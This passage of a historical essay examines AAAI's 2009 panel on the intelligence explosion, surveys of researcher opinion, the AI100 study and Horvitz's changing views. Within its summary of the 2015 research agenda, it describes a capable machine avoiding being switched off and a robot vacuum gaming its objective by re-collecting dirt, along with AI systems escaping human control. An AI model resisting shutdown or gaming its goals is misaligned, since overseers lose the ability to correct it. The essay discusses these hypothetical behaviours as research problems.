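No one in these polls was asked the panel's own question. Human-level AI, a Turing test, superintelligence and "every other aspect of human intelligence" are different targets, and only Müller and Bostrom's two-year question comes close to an intelligence explosion. There is even less to compare from the panel, because Horvitz and Selman recorded no vote.

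A vote would have helped less than one might think. Suppose that 80 per cent of AI researchers doubted an intelligence explosion and that the panel was a random sample of 25 of them. The standard error of the share of doubters on the panel would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08$$

so anything from about 64 to 96 per cent would be unremarkable. Microsoft could have moved two or three members and nobody would be able to detect it from the numbers. What the polls do make unlikely is a large effect, in which a profession that expected an explosion somehow produced a panel that didn't.

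Researchers outside the panel were often sceptical too, so the panel's scepticism is poor evidence of Microsoft's influence. The polls are less useful for judging the panel's advice to reassure the public, because nobody asked researchers in 2006 or 2009 whether AAAI should do that.

### Opinion since 2023

The most recent large survey of AI researchers with a published result on human-level AI took place in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had published at six leading venues, including the AAAI and IJCAI conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060. AI Impacts gives 2027 as the median date for a 10 per cent chance in the later survey.

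A 13-year shift in little more than a year suggests that many researchers change their forecasts in response to progress, as one would expect if they are reporting their honest judgement. Part of the shift may be due to a difference in who was surveyed, because the 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues. Researchers also gave substantially different answers when asked about "full automation" instead. AI has changed a lot since 2023, so opinion has probably moved again. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that it questions repeatedly, and in 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

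Only 15 per cent of those invited in 2023 responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had received an invitation but ignored it, as she does with most emailed requests for extra work from strangers.

These surveys mix people from companies and universities, and hardly anyone has separated the two groups to find out whether employers affect opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers the most direct comparison. It surveyed 111 AI professionals on questions including when people should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were more divided, and 36 per cent preferred rapid development. The survey found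 little agreement within or between the groups.

The industry group was very small. The paper gives the split as 66.3 per cent academics, 16.3 per cent industry and 9.3 per cent safety researchers, with a few others. These percentages give whole numbers of people out of 86 but not out of 111, so some respondents probably skipped the question about their work. That would make 57 academics and 14 people from industry, and the 36 per cent would be five people. With groups of this size, industry and academia would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before one could rule out chance with any confidence.

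Even a clear gap between company researchers and professors would be hard to interpret. People who are enthusiastic about AGI may take jobs at companies that want to build it, so a gap wouldn't show that working at a company had changed their opinions. The survey question was also about what people wanted, whereas the panel's scepticism was mainly about what would happen. The survey therefore doesn't show whether company researchers in 2009 were more sceptical than professors, and no poll from that time reported the two groups separately.

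### A second panel under a company president

Francesca Rossi of IBM led AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research while she was the society's president, which makes it a useful comparison with Horvitz's. In her introduction to the panel's report, Rossi says she selected "a very diverse group of 24 experienced AI researchers". Including her, the panel had 25 members, the same number as in 2008–09. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, holding monthly online calls and spending one full day together in January. Rossi announced the results at AAAI's 2025 conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

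Seven members had also been on the earlier panel: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. Four of the 25 listed a company as an employer: Rossi, Horvitz, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and Stone, who divided his time between Sony and the University of Texas. Another 15 people contributed to single chapters, and five of them worked for Google, Microsoft or Nvidia. According to a notice in the report, its findings are the members' opinions and not those of their institutions or companies. Horvitz and Selman wrote the interim report themselves, whereas each of the 17 chapters in the 2025 report listed its own chairs.

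Rossi also wanted the wider AAAI community's opinion, so the society ran a survey, which 475 people answered. About 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. The most quoted result is that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 70 per cent opposed halting research until full safety measures were in place, and that 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. In *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd writes that they wanted it "publicly owned", which is a stronger demand than public control. He also reports that 77 per cent prioritised AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI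 directly.

If the people who answered the AGI questions had the same mix of jobs as the whole survey, the doubt can't have come mainly from companies. Even if every corporate researcher was among the 76 per cent who were doubtful, about 70 per cent of everyone outside corporate research (57 of the remaining 81 percentage points) would have been doubtful too. But respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI. The group that answered on AGI may therefore have been smaller than 475 and had a different mix of jobs.

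This scepticism was awkward for much of the industry, which was spending enormous sums on scaling. The *2025 Landscape Report* from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies, cited the 76 per cent against the industry's claims that AGI could be as little as two years away. Companies wouldn't have liked the demand for public control either, though they presumably liked the opposition to a pause. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 79 per cent also thought that public perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality. AAAI's panel worried in 2009 about exaggeration by futurists and film-makers, but by 2025 companies were a major source of it.

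The 2025 panel treated safety very differently. Russell, who wasn't on the earlier panel, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. They made much the same case about badly chosen goals and self-preservation as Bostrom and Omohundro had made before the Asilomar meeting. They quoted Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Their research questions included what the early signs of AI systems escaping human control would be. Yoshua Bengio, another leading academic who has warned about catastrophe, contributed to the AGI chapter, alongside Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

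Most survey respondents were still more concerned with immediate problems. When asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75 per cent chose misinformation and 59 per cent chose privacy, which the 2009 panel had also emphasised. But 56 per cent thought that people who study short-term problems and people who study long-term ones should coordinate more.

Conitzer and Russell also explained why long-term danger had been unpopular with AI researchers as a subject. Because of the AI winters and other computer scientists' suspicion of the field, AI researchers "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role. This account supports the explanation that the 2009 panel was protecting the field. Both men know the profession well, though Russell has argued against this aversion for years and may make it sound more general than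 it was.

Rossi's panel shows that an AAAI president from a large company can preside over conclusions that many AI companies dislike and give space to people who warn about loss of control. It also suggests that the 2009 panel lacked such people because of the period, not because its president worked for a company. By 2025 Russell and Bengio were eminent AI researchers who held this view, so a president would include them just by inviting distinguished colleagues. In December 2025, AIhub published a video of Horvitz, Russell and the German computer scientist Holger Hoos discussing AGI, with Rossi as moderator.

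However, IBM depended less on scaling than Google or OpenAI did, so the panel's best-known figure was no great threat to Rossi's employer. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, but Horvitz was only one of 25 members this time. The two panels also share seven people, so they aren't independent cases. There is no suitable panel to compare them with, because AAAI lists only these two presidential panels on its website and a company employed the president both times.

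## Objections to the panel's scepticism and how it has fared

Many AI researchers of the time shared the panel's doubts, but their agreement did not show that the doubts were well founded. Between 2009 and 2014, critics complained that the panel had given no argument for its view, or that it was reassuring people about the wrong danger.

### The missing arguments

In November 2009, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of AI, collected questions for Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's arguments disagreed with him. He later cited the panel as an example. *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2009) contains one of the most detailed exchanges about the panel from those years.

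Yudkowsky had not studied the interim report. When Hanson quoted from it, he replied, "I don't see any arguments listed." He wanted what he called a modular analysis, which splits a question into parts that people can examine separately. Seeing none, he assumed that the members had exchanged a few snap judgements and moved on. He said he would have been impressed by a different account of how intelligence feeds back into further intelligence, if it fitted the historical evidence as well as his own did. Another commenter agreed that the panel had presented no useful analysis, which made it hard to know why its members held their views.

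Hanson defended the panel. Its members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so he found it hard to believe that they had missed the basic idea of intelligence speeding up its own growth. He thought leading AI researchers almost surely knew things about AI's possibilities that Yudkowsky didn't. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't written up his main arguments compactly for standard journals or asked the members for their reasons. Yudkowsky answered that the panel's members had no idea he existed.

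Hanson was right that an expert's opinion is evidence even without an argument, but how much it counts depends on whether the expertise covers the question. The panel's members knew better than almost anyone what AI programs could do in 2009. Nobody had any experience of a machine that improved itself, so their knowledge was less useful for judging how fast one would improve. It was also fair to ask for their reasons, because the panel itself had recommended sharing them with the public and AAAI had asked it to reflect on the validity of people's concerns. The best defence is that Horvitz and Selman were writing a short interim report and expected a final one to follow. That was a good excuse in 2009, but it stopped being one as years passed without a final report.

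Yudkowsky later did some of the work that a few panellists had asked for. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) proposed drawing up formal curves for the return on investment in intelligence, meaning how much extra ability a given amount of additional thought or computing power produces. Each side could then state which versions of its theory the historical record would refute. In the simple growth model $dI/dt = kI^p$, this means using evidence to argue about the value of $p$. Yudkowsky discussed human evolution, the growth of computing power and the improvement of chess programs, and acknowledged that people disagree about how to interpret each.

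The Singularity Institute's general case for an intelligence explosion mostly didn't address the panel's scepticism. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that a machine needn't be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, since chess programs already pursue goals without consciousness. This answers philosophers who think that a computer can't have a mind, but the panel's members had accepted human-level AI in principle and needed an argument about speed.

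### Machines that obey their owners

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was more worried about who would own the machines. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, dated 20 August 2010, he listed the panel, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as voices calming the public. Horvitz and Selman had named Kurzweil as a source of alarm, but Kurzweil had also written that AI would share people's values because it would become part of them. Hibbard considered this too comforting.

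Hibbard conceded much of the panel's point, writing that people may not have to fear losing control of machines. He feared instead that machines would serve their owners faithfully and harm everyone else. The machines could put masses of people out of work, invade their privacy, destabilise financial markets and give dictators unbeatable robot armies. In the longer run, he expected people to be able to buy intelligence. He argued that if a larger brain costs money and makes its owner richer, the rich can keep buying larger ones and nobody else can catch up. He wanted regulations, treaties, support for the unemployed and a public debate about what kind of future people want.

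The panel had partly anticipated Hibbard's objection, since AAAI's interim report covered privacy, weapons and malevolent uses of AI. However, better intrusion detection doesn't stop an owner from harming people legally, for instance by replacing a whole workforce, and the co-chairs didn't discuss such harm. The report's best reply therefore doesn't answer his objection. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) keep Hibbard's distinction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treating AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate challenges.

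Hibbard was less convincing about when such machines would arrive. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born, because the mind has a physical basis and, he argued, technology can do anything physically possible. He also cited IBM's Watson program, which was learning to play the quiz game Jeopardy at the level of human champions. But the panel's members had never denied that human-level AI was possible, and physical possibility doesn't show whether something will be built in decades or centuries.

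### Disappointment as evidence

Itamar Arel spoke about human-level AI at a workshop in March 2009, about two weeks after the panel met at Asilomar, according to the AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule*. In his comment on the 2012 reprint, he called AAAI's interim report "a solid reflection" of the field's disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. Without one, he wrote, researchers were bound to think of AI as the rather narrow systems they already had. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon, and that dismissing human-level AI could be a historic mistake.

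Arel's explanation is plausible, because Horvitz and Selman themselves mentioned the field's disappointing pace. But disappointment is also evidence. If researchers have been trying for decades without success, they should think success next year less likely than if they had only just started. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much less. Assume that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, and that at the outset every value of this chance was equally plausible. After $n$ years without one, the probability of a breakthrough in the next $m$ years is

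$$P = \frac{m}{n + m + 1}$$

Counting from the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, $n$ was 53 in 2009. The rule then gives a probability of about 8 per cent for the next 5 years, 24 per cent for the next 17 and 48 per cent for the next 50. It is crude and probably too pessimistic, since it leaves out growth in computing power. Even so, it suggests that the field's history justified doubts about the next few years but little confidence about the next fifty.

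Horvitz and Selman could fairly reply that the panel hadn't dismissed human-level AI, although Arel couldn't have known this from the interim report. Arel also gave deep learning as an example of a promising method, and it has since been very successful. He thought it showed the value of taking inspiration from the brain, but Selman later attributed its success to applying several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to ideas from the 1980s.

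The panel had rejected the singularity, the idea Vernor Vinge was famous for, but he responded by listing the points in its report that he especially agreed with. He added that the singularity differs from climate change because talk about it is only partly about avoiding disaster, and that more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". He didn't mention the panel's scepticism, so his friendly comment doesn't show that he had changed his mind.

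One of Vinge's points of agreement with the panel also weakens its case for scepticism. He wrote that AI research is only part of a much larger undertaking, because the demand for better computing, communication and automation comes from almost every direction. If so, people pursuing other goals could produce the ingredients of a self-improving system, which makes it less reassuring to look for a project aimed at self-improvement and fail to find one.

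### Suspicions about motive

None of these critics blamed Microsoft. Hibbard thought experts were reacting to frightening films. Yudkowsky suspected academics had "every status incentive to dismiss the silly", meaning they would lose standing by taking a strange idea seriously but lose nothing by getting it wrong. He named Horvitz as an example of the smart people on the panel and said he would listen if Horvitz offered a new argument.

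Hanson cited the panel again when he debated Yudkowsky in June 2011. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a commenter suspected "a tussle over funding", because enough noise about the dangers of AI might cost AAAI's members their grants. Someone on the 2009 thread had guessed that newspapers took the "presidential" panel for a study ordered by the US President, and that AAAI may have intended the confusion, but there is no evidence for this.

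The people who suspected AAAI of misleading the press did not suspect Microsoft, though they presumably would have been willing to, and Horvitz's Microsoft email address was at the top of the interim report. This is only weak evidence against corporate influence, because they had no inside knowledge of the panel. But the motives they suspected, status and research funding, fit an effort to protect the field much better than they fit corporate influence.

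### What panel members said later

In April 2014, panel member Tom Dietterich gave the kind of reasons that Yudkowsky had looked for. He said the panel had been interesting but "did not produce many concrete results", according to notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He didn't rule out a chain reaction of self-improvement, but saw no evidence that one was likely.

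Dietterich's main argument was about memory. He had worked on CALO, a digital assistant that DARPA funded in the 2000s. It learned from experience, but filled its disk drives after about a week. Few researchers were studying how a machine should forget, and he thought such limits would stop a system's abilities from growing exponentially. Several people from the project went on to develop Apple's Siri, which he said clearly posed no danger of runaway improvement.

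This describes the systems of the panel's time well, but it is a poor reason to expect the limit to last. Instead of accumulating memories, a machine can help engineers build a successor that starts with none but has better methods. Memory has remained difficult. Brookings, a US think tank, lists memory and continual learning among the limitations that AAAI's March 2025 report found in current models. Yet companies have kept making more capable systems by training new models.

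Dietterich also saw much less economic incentive to automate tasks that people already do well. This prediction has fared worse, because companies have since spent enormous sums trying to automate such tasks. A year later, in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) objected to the usual picture of the danger as a nuclear chain reaction, in which AI researchers seem to be piling up a material he called "Smartonium" until it explodes.

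Selman, the panel's co-chair, had changed his view more. His slides are undated, but their title, "Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?", is also the name of a session at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists him as a speaker in that session on 4 January 2015, along with Bostrom, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky and Vinge were on the discussion panel, and Hibbard was in the audience. The institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had brought together several people missing from the 2009 panel.

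Selman recalled that the panel had thought AI needed careful study but had felt "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he said, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main cause was that machine perception had finally started to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that the program would be given a description of its surroundings, but usually nothing could provide one. Selman described Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team raced in 2005, as driving around "blind". Once computers began to recognise objects and speech, all these older methods became more useful at once.

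This helps explain how the panel could have misjudged the pace of AI. When one missing part holds up the rest, progress on the other parts is hard to see, and the whole field seems to move more slowly than it does. The members could have known that perception was the bottleneck, but they apparently couldn't tell how soon it would be overcome.

In 2015 Selman still thought common sense was an important unknown. His example, which he credited to fellow panel member Etzioni, was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. A person knows at once that "it" means the table, and language models now interpret such sentences easily.

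Selman was giving his own impression of the field to an audience already interested in the danger. The 2013 IJCAI session on what would happen if AI succeeded provides some independent support. Bryson reported that the hall was full on a Friday afternoon, fuller than for many of the main lectures. But a full hall shows curiosity, not necessarily worry, and she remembered Thrun, a former member of the AAAI panel, as extremely optimistic, so the panel's members didn't all move in the same direction. Still, Selman gave technical reasons for the change, as one would expect if the panel's original scepticism had been an honest judgement about technology.

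### AI research by AI in 2026

According to New Scientist's account of the Pasadena briefing, most members doubted an intelligence explosion because no project at the time could lead to systems that improve themselves. That argument no longer works, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. In an open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows what its signatories expect. They could be wrong about how fast automation will go, but they work at the companies attempting it.

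Forecasters have also brought their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, uses a measure called the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In 2026, two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of its current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Doubling every 5.5 months multiplies the time horizon by about 4.5 in a year, and doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 8. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research down.

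People still do part of the research, and this matters because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes a share $f$ of research work $s$ times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

If AI sped up 80 per cent of research work tenfold, research would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, research could go at most five times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the other fifth. These numbers are only an illustration, and researchers would also change how they work if engineering took much less time. For the improvement to sustain itself without people, AI would have to take over the remaining fifth too.

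There is now a route to self-improving systems, and companies have made some progress on it, but they still need people. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion yet.

### A wrong forecast and a reasonable one

The panel's doubts about the near future have held up. Seventeen years have passed without an intelligence explosion, and in 2009 there was good reason not to expect one. Computers could barely recognize images or speech, a leading digital assistant ran out of disk space in a week, and even researchers who knew about neural networks had mostly given up on them. Someone who predicted the AI of 2026 from that evidence would have been partly lucky.

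The argument from current projects has held up less well. At the March 2009 workshop where Arel spoke, Mark Waser gave a talk on "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", so a few people were openly thinking about the subject. But the systems that now do AI research descend mainly from neural networks, which researchers were already developing in 2009 for tasks such as recognising speech and images. Someone who checked only the projects aimed at self-improvement would have missed that work. The members were right if they meant that no existing project would lead to self-improving AI without major new work, but wrong if they meant that nothing under way was an early step towards it.

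Some of the members' other forecasts are harder to judge. The estimate that human-level AI might take 1,000 years now looks badly mistaken, while the estimate of 20 years, which runs out in 2029, looks respectable. The members were right about "low likelihood" if they meant the following decade. If they meant the whole century, they had no good basis for the claim in 2009 and would have even less today.

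The advice to reassure the public is the hardest part to defend, even given what was known in 2009. The members' comfort depended on the state of AI projects, which could change, but Horvitz and Selman didn't mention any development that should make scientists less comfortable. They could have recommended that AAAI revisit the question once AI systems began to do useful AI research. The sceptics could have agreed to this without accepting anything they doubted, and AI systems have now met that condition.

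## What followed from the panel and how Horvitz's position developed

AAAI set no date for revisiting the panel's conclusions. In early 2014, Horvitz proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year study of AI's effects on people and society, so that researchers would keep returning to the panel's questions. Stanford accepted in June, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) began that autumn.

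AI100 is the panel's clearest successor. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz wrote that it "has its roots" in the panel, and the preface to its first report calls the panel its model. These acknowledgments don't show whether the panel's framing lasted. The panel had treated an intelligence explosion as far-fetched, near-term problems as serious, and AI researchers as the right people to judge, and a later project could cite the panel without keeping all three views.

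### A study meant to last a century

Horvitz chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host. He and his wife paid for the study themselves, and by his account the gift is large enough to fund it for the full century. A Standing Committee with rotating members oversees AI100, and a faculty director runs it. Every five years the committee recruits a Study Panel, which works for about a year and publishes a report. The committee can order special studies in between. Stanford is to keep a public archive, so later panels should be able to check what earlier ones predicted.

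This arrangement corrects some of the 2009 panel's weaknesses. It doesn't depend on one AAAI president's term, and people would notice if a report didn't appear. But Horvitz funded AI100, wrote its founding memo and sat on its first Standing Committee while helping to run a Microsoft laboratory. His role in AI100 was therefore more lasting than his role in the AAAI panel. He had less control over any one report's conclusions, though, because he wasn't on the Study Panel that wrote it.

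The memo lists 18 topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind, including the loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz described two ways this might happen, a slow and "insidious" refinement of systems and a faster evolution towards a singularity. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. He also wrote that the possibility had been raised by scientists as well as in science fiction. This quietly corrected AAAI's interim report, in which he and Selman had attributed the worry to lay people and popular culture.

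The memo leans toward a reassuring answer, however. Horvitz wrote that people's anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce those anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. He didn't mention that a study could also show the danger to be greater than most people think and make them more anxious.

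Under the heading of communication, Horvitz asked how anxiety about losing control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down important AI research. This is some of the best direct evidence that he wanted to protect the field. Besides professional pride, he was motivated by the belief that people were already dying because of delays in bringing AI into hospitals, and that such missed opportunities would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced. He had trained as a doctor and could easily have believed this whether or not he worked at Microsoft. But it is a forecast about which harms would be greater, and the memo contains no estimate of either.

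At this stage Horvitz was speaking independently of Microsoft, which had no known position on superintelligence. He used his own money and a university's name. The fear that public alarm would delay research was consistent with Microsoft's interests, as it was with those of every AI laboratory.

### The first AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the 17-member Study Panel. He and four other members (Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe) had served on the 2009 panel. Three members worked for companies: Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Astro Teller of X, owned by Google's parent company, and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research. Unlike the 2009 panel, this one included scholars of law and economics. It didn't include Russell, Bostrom or anyone else well known for warning about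 superintelligence.

Horvitz and the rest of the Standing Committee had asked the panel to consider AI and life in 2030, then narrowed the subject to a typical North American city and left out military uses. A fifteen-year horizon was sensible for self-driving cars and healthcare, but it gave the panel little reason to examine something that most AI researchers expected later, if at all. The memo allowed the committee to order a special study of the longer term, but it chose life in 2030 as the subject of the first report.

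Stone's panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" because nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intent of their own, and nobody was likely to in the near future. This is much like the 2009 argument from current projects, and it has the same limits. It supports quite well the claim that no threat was imminent. But the panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible", and the state of technology in 2016 has little bearing on what is possible.

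In 2009 the AAAI panel's members agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. That doesn't strictly contradict the 2016 statement, since one can believe it and still doubt that machines could surpass people. But the 2016 statement is more dismissive, and the summary that contains it gives no argument for "probably".

Stone explained afterwards that the panel had made "a conscious decision not to give credence to this". That confirms the omission was deliberate but hardly explains it. The panel was choosing what readers should regard as a serious question. Horvitz's memo had listed superintelligence as a subject for study only two years earlier. Stone, a Texas professor whose panel had one Microsoft employee among its 17 members, therefore dismissed superintelligence more firmly than Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who had founded the project.

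Horvitz didn't publicly object, though. He and six others signed the preface, in which they thanked Stone for his "wise, skillful, and dedicated leadership". Stone's panel also repeated the memo's worry about public fear, warning that if society met AI mainly with suspicion, missteps would slow its development or drive it underground, which would impede work on safety too. The point about safety is a real argument, since secret research is harder to check, but the same panel had just told readers that there was little to worry about.

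AI100 kept most of the panel's 2009 framing, and kept it longest where the same people were involved. A second report came out in 2021 under a different chair, Michael Littman.

### The research agenda of 2015

Work by researchers who were more worried also followed from the panel. At the start of 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, where Selman described how the mood had changed since the panel. On 12 January, the institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives examples of such research. AAAI's *AI Magazine* had already published the article in 2015, by which time the letter had more than 8,000 signatures.

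The article cited the AAAI panel in three places. In the introduction, Russell and his co-authors wrote that the wish to maximise AI's benefit to society had motivated the panel, and that their document could be seen as "a natural continuation" of such efforts. They therefore claimed the panel as a forerunner with the same purpose, but did not say that it had prompted their work. They mentioned it again as a project on professional ethics, and finally when discussing how to keep control of very capable systems.

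Long-term risk has one of the article's two main parts. Russell and colleagues first set out four technical problems for the systems of the day, then returned to the same four for systems that might one day surpass people:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system right. For a system that rewrites itself, each version might have to prove that the next one is safe, and a result by the logician Kurt Gödel rules out the obvious way of doing this when both use equally powerful logic.
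- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt repeatedly. It would satisfy its instructions perfectly.
- Security asks how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system, and in the long term also how to contain a system that might itself be the attacker.
- Control asks whether people can fix a system once it is running. A machine that is switched off can't finish its task, so a capable machine may try to avoid being switched off, whatever the task is.

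The 2009 panel had recommended work on verification, but it published nothing like this list. Its first subgroup doubted large-scale loss of control without explaining how such a loss might happen. Russell and colleagues described specific ways a system could go wrong, which other researchers could then work on or refute.

In the article, Russell and colleagues also quote AAAI's interim report. They include the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, then its call for research on verification and for a better definition of an intelligence explosion. They replace the scepticism about loss of control with an ellipsis, and end the quotation before the advice to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". They didn't misrepresent the panel, because the first line keeps its overall scepticism. But a reader would take the panel for a cautious supporter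 of research on superintelligence, and wouldn't learn that it had also wanted to reassure the public.

So the panel helped make the subject respectable for people who disagreed with its conclusion. Anyone proposing research on an intelligence explosion in 2015 could point out that AAAI had recommended some of it six years earlier. The co-chairs may not have intended this use of their report, but they didn't resist it. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Parkes, all former panel members, gave Russell and colleagues feedback on the article. The article also lists Horvitz's early research on reasoning with limited computing power among the foundations that could make very capable systems more predictable.

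Horvitz also signed the open letter, as did Hawking and Musk. Signing committed him to very little, since the letter called for research and gave no estimate of how likely a disaster was. Etzioni signed too, though he thought the press was giving too much attention to the risks.

### Horvitz and Gates

Later that month, in a video marking his receipt of the Feigenbaum Prize, an AAAI award, Horvitz mentioned the long-term concern about losing control of certain kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Critics of his position most often remember him for this remark. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted it with Hawking's warning the previous month that AI could end the human race.

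His reason had changed since 2009. The panel reportedly argued that no current project could lead to self-improving systems. In 2015 Horvitz said that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use. That is a prediction about human behaviour, and it leaves open the possibility that control might be lost if people were careless. It is also a strange basis for reassurance, because people who feel reassured may take fewer precautions. Horvitz could answer that he was describing what researchers like him intended to do, not telling them they could relax.

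This statement fits the corporate-influence explanation better than any of his others. According to the BBC, he said in the same interview that over a quarter of his unit's attention and resources now went to AI, and he called AI the "next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" among large technology companies. He also mentioned Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, which was about to launch on desktop computers. The coming launch gave him an obvious reason to sound calm, and he had no reason on that scale in 2009.

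Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, contradicted Horvitz within days. BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* reports a Reddit question-and-answer session in which Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs for people first, which could be positive, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand "why some people are not concerned". He also said he was working with Microsoft on a personal assistant.

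Microsoft probably had no company line on loss of control, since Gates, its founder, and Horvitz, the head of one of its laboratories, publicly took opposite sides in the same month. Horvitz's remark suited the company's products, but Gates didn't make a similar remark even though it would have suited them too.

By April, Horvitz was playing down the disagreement. *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015) quotes him as saying that he and Gates had discussed the subject at length and felt they agreed that it needed attention. He remained "largely optimistic", but said people "shouldn't just march ahead in a carefree manner". Galef was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted to show that leading researchers took the danger seriously, and Gates's side of the conversation comes only from Horvitz. Even so, the quotation is long enough to make Horvitz's own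 position clear.

### Low probability as a reason to do research

In a public radio interview, Horvitz gave the argument that connects his optimism with his support for research. Even someone who thinks that loss of control is unlikely should want scientists to study superintelligence, he said, because the cost would be so high if it happened. Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $r$ the share of the risk that research could remove. Research that costs $c$ is then worthwhile if

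$$p \times r \times L > c$$

Suppose $p$ is only one in a thousand and research would remove one per cent of the risk. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the research would save 80,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument holds even if $p$ is small. Russell and colleagues made the same point by comparing safety research to home insurance, which people buy although they don't expect their house to burn down.

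There are two obvious objections. If $L$ is large enough, the calculation seems to justify spending on almost any imaginable catastrophe, however implausible. And if nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would be like, $r$ may be close to zero, meaning early research would achieve almost nothing. Listing particular technical problems partly answers the second objection, since some of them, like the dirt-collecting robot, already exist in simple forms.

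Under this argument, the same small $p$ could justify a research programme but not a pause, which matters for Horvitz's later views. Research is cheap, whereas slowing AI down would have far more serious consequences if he was right that delays already lead to deaths.

Horvitz and Dietterich brought these views together in a 2015 article for computer scientists. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing* quotes them as saying that researchers must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judge the risk to be "very small and far in the future". They wanted researchers to work even more intensely on near-term problems. They also argued that an AI system must work out what people intend rather than carry out commands literally, a point close to Russell's concern about validity.

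Two former panel members were thus still describing the risk much as the panel had in 2009, but the advice had changed. AAAI's interim report had recommended telling outsiders that the radical outcomes were unlikely, along with doing some research. Horvitz and Dietterich told their colleagues to investigate those outcomes even though they were unlikely. Microsoft promoted the article on its own research site, which suggests that the company was comfortable with this. A very small, distant risk doesn't deter customers, and an employee who studies it makes the company look responsible.

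### The Partnership on AI and Aether

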